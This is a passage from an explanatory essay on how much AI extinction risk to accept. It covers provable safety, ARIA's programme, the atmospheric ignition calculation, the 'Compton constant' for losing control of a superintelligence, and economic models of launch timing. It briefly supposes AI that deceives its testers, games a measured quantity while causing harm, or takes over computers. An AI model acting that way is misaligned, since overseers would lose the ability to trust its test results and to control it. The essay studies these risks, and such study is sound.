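Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a machine or an online chatbot is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware. There has been progress on this for chatbots. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes a tool that lets customers verify which model answered them, though with an overhead of 70 to 95 times. This would let a customer check whether a proof about a model applies to the service they are using,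 but it wouldn't establish that the answer is safe.

Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It works best where the science is solid and chaos doesn't dominate, as in electrical grids and supply chains. She also limits it to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles. A superintelligence might well be able to do that, and then the most developed plan for proving AI safe would not apply to the systems that prompt much of the worry about extinction.

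### ARIA's change of plan

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop these methods. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. Its original goals were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

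The programme first changed because AI was progressing quickly. It had set aside £18 million for a team to train AI models for this work. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that he expected AI to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking specifications, models and proofs.

The second change was political. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including some that would confine AI agents and protect the code on Android devices. This work could make it harder for a rogue AI to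 take over computers. But ARIA gave up its original route to controlling the most powerful systems because countries were unlikely to agree to it in time, and a proof could not have changed that.

### The choices that cheaper proofs leave

Someone has to decide what counts as harm. The pump's limit of 20 stands in for "the patient isn't poisoned", and doctors can correct it as they learn more. Tegmark and Omohundro mention the requirement "don't drive humanity extinct", but suggest starting with easier ones, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without a valid password. Even a precise ban on extinction would permit a permanent dictatorship. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people or AI systems aim for it. A powerful AI might keep the measured quantity within bounds while causing the harm the measure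 was meant to detect.

Choosing a world model also involves a value judgement. If the model for a drug-dosing system includes kidney failure, it protects the few patients who have it, but without a sensor to detect the condition, the other patients are denied treatment. Someone must also decide what probability of harm the proof may leave, and the total risk is higher because the model itself may be wrong. A hospital can compare the risk of an overdose with the risk of leaving the disease untreated, and it can learn from past cases, which people estimating the risk of extinction don't have.

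Dalrymple and colleagues write that "collective deliberation" should ideally settle the risk criteria. They argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier because regulators and the public can challenge each assumption. This is an advantage over an AI whose training is secret, but people who can't read formal logic would have to trust someone who can to explain the specification.

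Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires companies to show that a drug is safe before they sell it. Society would agree on the standards, and hardware would enforce them automatically. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark went further and said that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. But the FDA gets its authority from Congress, and its officials weigh a drug's benefits against its dangers. Automatic enforcement would replace inspectors, but legislators would still be needed. The scheme also allows for higher-level rules that set a voting procedure for changing the other rules. Hardware could enforce that procedure exactly, but people would first have to agree on who gets a vote.

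Making proofs easier to produce would make some of these choices easier. A hospital could ask for proofs about a hundred possible dose limits instead of one, compare how each would affect its patients, and discard any limit that is worse than another in every respect. AI tools can also look for cases in which a specification permits something its writers would strongly object to. ARIA has funded six teams to work on connecting specifications with social values and governance, and Ammann wants methods that let the people affected deliberate about acceptable risk.

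As proofs become easier to produce, however, the remaining choices become more prominent. When a proof took 20 person-years, the effort required decided most questions about what to verify. Now a regulator who doesn't require a proof must give a reason other than effort. Ammann writes that as proof scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. There will also be far more of them to examine. The seL4 team spent years on a single kernel, while the Anthropic project needed specifications for 239 test programs and could convert them from existing tests. Where no such tests exist, officials will be tempted to let AI write the specifications too. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept AI's help with that step but want humans to control it.

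## The 1940s atmospheric ignition calculation and its proposed AI counterpart

In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists on the American atomic bomb project in Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb's heat started this reaction, and the reaction's own heat kept it going, the whole atmosphere might burn, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

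J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled by train to discuss the question with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later wrote that they had concluded more experiments were necessary, according to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Meanwhile, the theorist Hans Bethe worked through the problem. In the 1991 interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he remembered finding ignition "just incredibly unlikely".

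### Heat gained and heat lost

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in August 1946, in the secret Los Alamos report LA-602. They reasoned much as one would about an ordinary fire, which spreads only if the burning material produces heat faster than it loses it.

The heat gained comes from nitrogen fusion. The heat lost goes mainly into X-rays. In air this hot, electrons have come loose from their atoms, and they give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. The surrounding air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen. The physicists calculated both rates at a range of temperatures and defined

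safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain.

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. They found that it was above 1 at every temperature they considered, though it fell as the air got hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees.

The real margin is much larger than 1.6. Where the physicists didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that favoured ignition. They assumed, for example, that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched with enough energy would react, and that each reaction would release as much energy as the most favourable one. Also, no bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. The hot region would have to be over 50 metres in radius, or the fast particles from the reactions would fly out of it before passing on their energy. Heating that much air would take the energy of more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, whereas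 the first bomb, tested at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, split about one kilogram.

Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler argument five months before LA-602. An atomic bomb heats the air around it to about a million degrees, while the centre of the Sun is at about 20 million. Even there, the likeliest reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. The Sun keeps burning only because its radiation escapes so slowly, whereas a small ball of hot air or water loses its heat almost at once.

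The argument needed bridging assumptions. Wiescher and Langanke point out that before the Trinity test nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not call ignition strictly impossible. Bethe answered that the theory was reliable at these low energies, and that even the strongest reaction it allowed would fall short of ignition by many powers of ten. LA-602 covered only simple ways for the burning to spread. It mentioned a "distant" chance that the burning could spread in a more complicated way, and recommended further work.

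Later work supported LA-602's conclusion. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, measured the fusion of nitrogen and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1975 Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, reported a computer calculation in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. It used an energy source of 375 megatons, nearly 20,000 times the Trinity explosion, and deliberately exaggerated reaction rates. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the source, and Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

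### Compton's three in a million

LA-602 does not contain a probability. The famous figure comes from a 1959 *American Weekly* article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent retells the story in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. In his retelling, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, but the calculations put it slightly lower.

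Later writers disagree about the number. Horgan gives it as slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the paper that named an AI risk after Compton, gives three in 100,000, about 90 times Horgan's figure, and calls the story apocryphal.

Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced the figure of three in a million. He still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck's account, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Bethe disputed the figure, but not always for the same reason. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. He had also told Horgan that Compton never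 saw the detailed calculations. The most likely explanation is that three in a million was roughly the risk Compton felt he could accept, and that nobody had calculated the actual probability.

The estimate in Buck's story, "slightly less than three in a million", is a claim about nuclear physics that more physics could correct. The risk threshold, "no more than three in a million", depends on what the bomb was for and what its makers thought they could lose. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. That is fewer than the war killed on an average day, so someone who expected the bomb to end the war might have accepted the risk, though they might not have if they also counted all future generations.

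The reasons for taking the risk could also change without any change in the physics. Compton told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. By the time of the Trinity test, Germany had surrendered.

Very few people made the decision. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Compton and Oppenheimer chose to continue, and says that few people knew of the scientists' fears before Buck's article. The project was secret, so neither voters nor other countries could object. The public heard about the danger from people who had already concluded that there was none. After the bombs had exploded, Time reported Bethe's assurance to a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". LA-602 stayed secret until 1973.

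Kent found the same habit among physicists half a century later. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new particle collider, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Two groups of physicists used the survival of the Moon and the stars to set upper limits on the risk. In a first draft, one group described even a limit of one in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew the remark after Kent objected, but as he understands it, the US government had approved the experiments based on that draft.

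An upper limit can be far above the true risk, which in this case may well have been zero. The physicists had good theoretical reasons to think it was. But Kent was right that they had decided what risk was acceptable without giving any argument for why. By comparing the risk with the rules on radiation, he arrived at a threshold of about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations are given no weight. That is about three billion times stricter than Compton's. He wanted experts with no stake in the matter to debate such thresholds, and society to agree on them, before anyone proposes a particular experiment.

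### When the calculation itself may be wrong

It is very hard to show that a risk is as small as Kent wanted, because the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument in a safety report is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only figure a safety report can supply. P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

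Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the second term. Making the report's own estimate ten times smaller would hardly change the total, but a second team that checked the argument could reduce it a great deal.

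A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They also discuss a safety argument from the Brookhaven debate that had about 30 steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The argument did have a gap, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Two researchers found and repaired the gap after the collider had been running for five years.

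A later Los Alamos prediction turned out worse. On 1 March 1954, the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The science was mature, and the designers understood the theory, worked carefully and knew how much was at stake. But their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

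Castle Bravo's yield was two to four times the prediction. If LA-602 had underestimated the fusion rate by as much, its safety factor of 1.6 would have disappeared. But an error of that size would have made no difference at the temperatures bombs produce in air, because the reaction there falls short by many powers of ten. A flaw could have mattered only if the physicists had overlooked a whole process, as the designers of Castle Bravo did.

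The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to estimate well. If the careful reader had estimated it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would have been only two in a billion. Even if LA-602 had contained an error, air might still have been impossible to ignite. Ord and colleagues recommend adding arguments that don't depend on the first. Bethe's comparison with the stars is an example, though he regarded it as only supplementary because the temperatures inside stars are themselves theoretical.

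Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the estimated risk. It tends to raise a report's estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher, and to lower an estimate near 100%. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it is, the overall estimate drops to about 81%. The correction often matters less for moderate risks.

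Another objection is that any argument could be flawed, so the formula seems to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that, as far as anyone knows, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. That reply doesn't work for a technology that has a plausible way of causing disaster. Ord and colleagues also consider the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

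The formula also applies to the safety proofs in the previous section. Even if a proof makes P(X|A) zero, P(X) can be well above zero.

### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues use the term *Compton constant* for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence when they rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to oversee it. They point out that American regulators already set numerical limits for other technologies, such as a less than one in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. They want a similar limit for AI, and hope that more realistic tests of oversight will eventually provide an estimate of the Compton constant.

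The name "Compton constant" is a little unfortunate, because the constant is an estimate of risk, whereas the one number Compton may actually have supplied was a threshold for acceptable risk. Even a perfectly measured Compton constant would not show whether people should go ahead.

Companies will not build and oversee a superintelligence only once. If the Compton constant is p, and people run the same risk at regular intervals of length τ, the probability that they are still in control after time t is

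P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

This is the formula for repeated risks of ruin, applied to control. If p is 1% and people take the risk every month, they take it 120 times in ten years, and the probability of keeping control throughout is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Engels and colleagues also define a control half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. In this example it is 69 months, a little under six years.

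A society can improve its chances by making each trial safer or by running fewer trials. If the monthly risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance of keeping control for ten years would rise to about 89%. If the risk stayed at 1% but people took it only once a year, the chance would be about 90%. Making each trial safer depends mainly on engineers, but a law that limits how often companies train more powerful systems could reduce the number of trials even if engineers make no progress.

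The exponential decay depends on the trials being independent, and they might not be. The 1% could instead express doubt about whether a method of oversight works at all, with a 1% chance that it fails at the first attempt and a 99% chance that it works every time. Then the chance of keeping control for ten years is 99%, not 30%, even though the risk in the first month is 1% in both cases. In the language of Ord and colleagues, the argument for the method is either sound or flawed, and which it is doesn't change from month to month. However, more capable systems might defeat a method that worked on earlier ones, in which case the risk would grow and even the 30% would be too optimistic.

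### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Compton's physicists could use well-tested laws to work out whether air could burn, but nobody has comparable laws for working out whether a superintelligence would escape human control. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree on p. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put it at 10% to 20% in 2023, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it negligible.

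The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the record of past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no similar precedent and no adequate theory to predict it, so estimates of its risk rest only on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on judgements that nobody can check.

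Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a similar complaint about "false precision". They write that a poll of AI scientists collects opinions, but the results look like measurements. They also think the numbers distort priorities, because multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any present harm. And they suspect that forecasters neglect dangers with complicated causes, such as the gradual decay of democracies until they can no longer cope with a serious threat.

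The estimates give the critics some support. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave 0.38%, and months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so these figures are also out of date.

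Even without giving a number, a government that allows or forbids companies to build superintelligence is implicitly judging whether the risk is acceptable. Other people can at least criticise an explicit estimate. The estimates may also become easier to check. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a method of estimating risk also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can compare those predictions with what happens. Researchers could do this for AI by predicting how often overseers will fail to catch weaker systems misbehaving, though success there wouldn't prove that the method works for a superintelligence. Some of the uncertainty may therefore be temporary, and not trans-scientific in Weinberg's sense.

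Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of risk levels, including negligible risk. Better defences against cyberattacks, for instance, would be useful whether or not AI threatens human survival. This advice is sensible where such policies exist, and it resembles choosing by dominance. But neither banning superintelligence nor permitting it makes sense across the whole range.

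The estimates may matter less for that choice than the thresholds. Compton's limit of three in a million rules out building superintelligence at a risk of either 0.38% or 20%, while the limit of about 97% in Bostrom's simplest model allows it at both. The highest of these estimates is about 50 times the lowest, but Bostrom's limit is more than 300,000 times Compton's.

An estimate that the risk is negligible, such as LeCun's, could satisfy both limits, but it would need a very reliable argument behind it. If the argument has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the risk in that case must be below three in 100,000 to stay within Compton's limit. LA-602 and Bethe's comparison with the stars could support a claim that strong about the atmosphere. Nobody has yet produced an argument of similar quality about superintelligence.

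## Economic models of how much AI risk to accept

Compton seems to have chosen his limit of three in a million by feel. Some economists and philosophers instead calculate a limit from how much people value wealth, health and extra years of life. Their models address the planning question directly by working out how much risk to accept, how long to wait or how much to spend on safety.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI could raise economic growth from 2% a year, about the American average for the past 150 years, to 10%, but might also kill everyone. He asks how large that risk can be before the growth is no longer worth it.

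### Growth against extinction

The answer depends mostly on what extra money is worth to people who already have plenty. Economists use the word *utility* for a measure of how good a person's life is for her. A thousand euros adds more utility to a poor person's life than to a millionaire's, so a graph of utility against consumption flattens as consumption rises. Jones describes how sharply it curves with a number, γ:

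- If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. Economists call this log utility.
- If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility never rises above a certain ceiling.

To compare wealth with survival, Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. He also uses an estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times what she consumes in a year. When γ is 2, these figures make the utility of a year of life

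u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Today c is 1 and utility is 6. With infinite consumption it would be 7. Limitless wealth would therefore make a year of life only a sixth better, which is a poor reason to risk losing all one's remaining years.

In Jones's simplest model, a society chooses how long to run the AI, and each year of use brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. People have more to lose as they get richer. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With log utility, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33%. They should stop after four and a half years if γ is 2, at a total risk of 4%, and after less than two and a half years if γ is 3, at a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead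 of 1%, they should never start, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. These are the largest risks of extinction worth taking in it:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
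| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. This matters much more than infinite wealth when γ is 2 or 3, because comfortable people gain little from more goods but much from another century of life. Jones (2025) rounds the results in the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, to 33% with log utility, 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, and 25% if AI halves the death rate. The "2% or less" fits a γ of 3, but the paper's second model gives nearly 5% for a γ of 2.

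Economists can estimate γ from how people gamble small sums or buy insurance, but they have no observations of people choosing whether to risk human extinction. Jones chooses a value for γ partly by looking at the results it produces. With log utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. He finds that unappealing and takes it as a point in favour of a higher γ. This is sensible, but it means that a judgement about acceptable risk helps to select the γ from which acceptable risk is then calculated.

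### Paying to reduce the risk

A government can also assume that companies will build advanced AI, and ask how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP per person.

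That budget would make sense only if the money removed the whole risk. To allow for spending that achieves less, Jones works out the best share of GDP to spend, s, from the formula

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million gives a V of about 180. Jones assumes a 1% risk and quite ineffective spending, with η at 0.01. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the best budget is about 1.8% of GDP a year.

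With other inputs, the best choice can be to spend nothing. Jones ran ten million simulations, varying the risk (from 0 to 2%), the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. The best budget was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of them and zero in 33%. It tended to be zero when the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, but adds that few people think this was the best amount.

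All these figures leave out future generations. Counting a future population as large as today's raises the best budget in Jones's main example from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. People who disagree about how much the future matters can therefore agree on a minimum budget, provided they roughly agree on the risk and on what the money could achieve. This makes the case for some spending more robust than any of the thresholds for building.

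### Bostrom's rule for launching now or never

Bostrom counts years of life instead of consumption, and assumes that superintelligence could lengthen life far more than Jones supposes. His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. It uses five quantities:

- x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once.
- m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence.
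- m₁ is her yearly chance of dying after a successful launch.
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the chance of dying is m every year, a person can expect to live another 1/m years. Without superintelligence she can therefore expect q₀/m₀ years, adjusted for quality. With an immediate launch she can expect (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. The launch is better when the second amount is larger, which happens when

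x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If m₀ is 1/40 and the quality of life doesn't change, the rule gives the two thresholds mentioned at the start. The threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, if success brings 1,400 years of life, and 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, if it brings 60. If those 60 years were twice as good, the second threshold would rise to 67%.

The threshold also depends on what people could achieve without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research could raise life expectancy to 700 years, the threshold would drop from 97% to 50%. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing would be a reason to wait longer, but he thinks such treatments are more likely if superintelligence is several decades away.

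Bostrom requires both quality weights in the rule to be positive, so it cannot represent an outcome worse than death, such as a tyranny that keeps people alive and miserable. He also says in a footnote that x could stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader of the paper pointed out that a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would then pass the test as easily as a 96% chance of killing everyone, although most people would call the first mass murder. Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people feel these are different, which might lead them to accept less risk of extinction than his models allow.

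### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when research has made superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's timing model, research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. (If research removes a fraction g of the risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g), which is close to g when g is small.)

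Suppose that launching today would carry a 50% risk and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's figures for death rates, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk has dropped to about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and roughly four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

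The formula gives these waiting times:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% | Wait if it is now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The waits are longest when the initial risk is very high and research makes slow but useful progress. If research is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. Waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and people die in the meantime.

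Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which gives a year of life less weight the further in the future it lies. In his formulas, a discount rate of 3% works like an extra 3% chance of dying each year, both before and after the launch. It lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97% to about 44%. If the risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it each year, it moves the best launch date from today to about 29 years from now. Both changes come entirely from caring less about the distant future, since the technology and the danger stay the same.

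Impatience has the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because people then want the better life to start soon. But with a 3% discount rate and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, people should still wait if the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards, because they have a good chance of living to see a safer launch.

A more detailed version of the model lets the speed of safety research vary. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months once they have AGI itself to study, fast progress for about another year, and much less after that. On these assumptions, it is usually best to pause for a few months or years between building AGI and releasing it widely, and it can also be best to build it sooner.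 Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the best plan is to speed up and launch after 1.3 years.

The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress at the end, a bridging assumption that nobody can test yet. It also depends on whether researchers can trust their test results. In another version of the model, they test the finished system repeatedly, and a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom says that such tests would usually not distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so they could hardly confirm that a system meets Jones's stricter limits. Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, adds that tests become worthless if the AI is able and inclined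 to deceive its testers.

### Judgements about risk and about whose lives count

These results depend on ethical choices, such as the attitude to risk, as well as on facts about AI. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged and Bostrom's simplest model treats it as a fair bet. He therefore tries a version in which extra years matter less to someone who already has many. With a curvature of 0.26, taken from studies in health economics, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as a life of 40 years, instead of 35 times. That lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%. Jones's values of 2 and 3 are not directly comparable, because they describe the value of extra consumption, not extra years.

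Häggström doubts that models like these describe what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they would not accept even 1%. He offers no survey to support this. He also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the largest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately, because the risks accumulate. At 2% per release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

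Another choice is whether to count future generations. Bostrom leaves them out. In the online discussion of his paper, he defended this by arguing that voters and governments usually care about an even narrower group, since they give little weight to foreigners alive today. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

Counting future people can justify accepting more risk or less. Jones imagines a world in which the same number of people are born every year and AI would double the length of their lives. Someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%, because the future would be twice as valuable if humanity survived. If AI would not lengthen life, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. Jones's example assumes that people must take the gamble now or never. If they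 could wait a century and then double lifespans safely, future generations would gain nearly as much and risk far less. This is why Bostrom's earlier work could favour very long delays.

A planner also has to decide how to weigh the lives of people who are alive now. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to bring the best date forward. Others might think that dying at 20 is much worse than dying at 70, after a full life, and that the young therefore deserve more weight and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent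 health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how they would compare a long extension of their lives with a young person's chance of reaching 70.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Nobody controls the launch date, and he lists more than a dozen ways in which an attempt to delay it could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. An exemption for national security might move the work into secret military projects, or a temporary halt might become permanent. His formulas include none of these possibilities, and judging how likely they are requires knowledge of politics. Häggström objects to a different passage, in which Bostrom limits the paper to people alive today. He thinks it would let Bostrom disown reckless advice as the mere outcome of a calculation, and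 he wants Bostrom to take responsibility for choosing to publish that calculation first. He has a point, since readers will remember the advice to be swift more easily than its limits.

### The missing consent

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent even if the operation would lengthen her life on average. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks the omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

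In his 2025 paper, Häggström explains why he doesn't ask for more than a majority. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, but nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole world. Giving every person a veto would let a single objector block superintelligence, and the same rule would block nearly every large project. Without a veto, though, some people will bear the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström concludes that the public should decide together, in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, but he saw no sign of such elections in 2025.

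A majority vote protects people much less than a patient's right to refuse treatment does, since three billion people could vote against superintelligence and still have to face the danger. A decision to wait also affects people who have not agreed to it. For example, a dying woman who would gladly take the risk might lose her only chance of a cure. A vote would still give both groups a say, which they would not have if a company decided alone. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but it leaves the decision to the developer.

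Replying in the online discussion to other critics who made related points, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend his focus on existing people as the correct view overall. It might be one part of a more complex view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where different moral theories bargain over what to do. He also thought it likely that processes that are not "maximally legitimate" will determine the outcome, so the main question may be how people with some influence can nudge it. This forecast may well be accurate, but it does not answer Häggström, because people with influence over such a process can use that influence to demand a vote.

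### Voting on a launch date

Even voters who accept Bostrom's model and care only about their own lives will want different launch dates if their life expectancies differ. Suppose again that the risk is 50% today and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A sick woman who can expect ten more years should want a launch in about four months. A man who can expect 40 more years should want to wait about nine years, and a student who can expect 60 should want to wait about 13 years.

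In this model, each person's prospects improve steadily as the launch date approaches her favourite date from either side. Preferences with this shape are called single-peaked. When voters have such preferences, the median (middle) of their favourite dates beats every other date in a head-to-head majority vote. Here the median is the man's date. He and the sick woman will vote against any later date, and he and the student will vote against any earlier one. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948.

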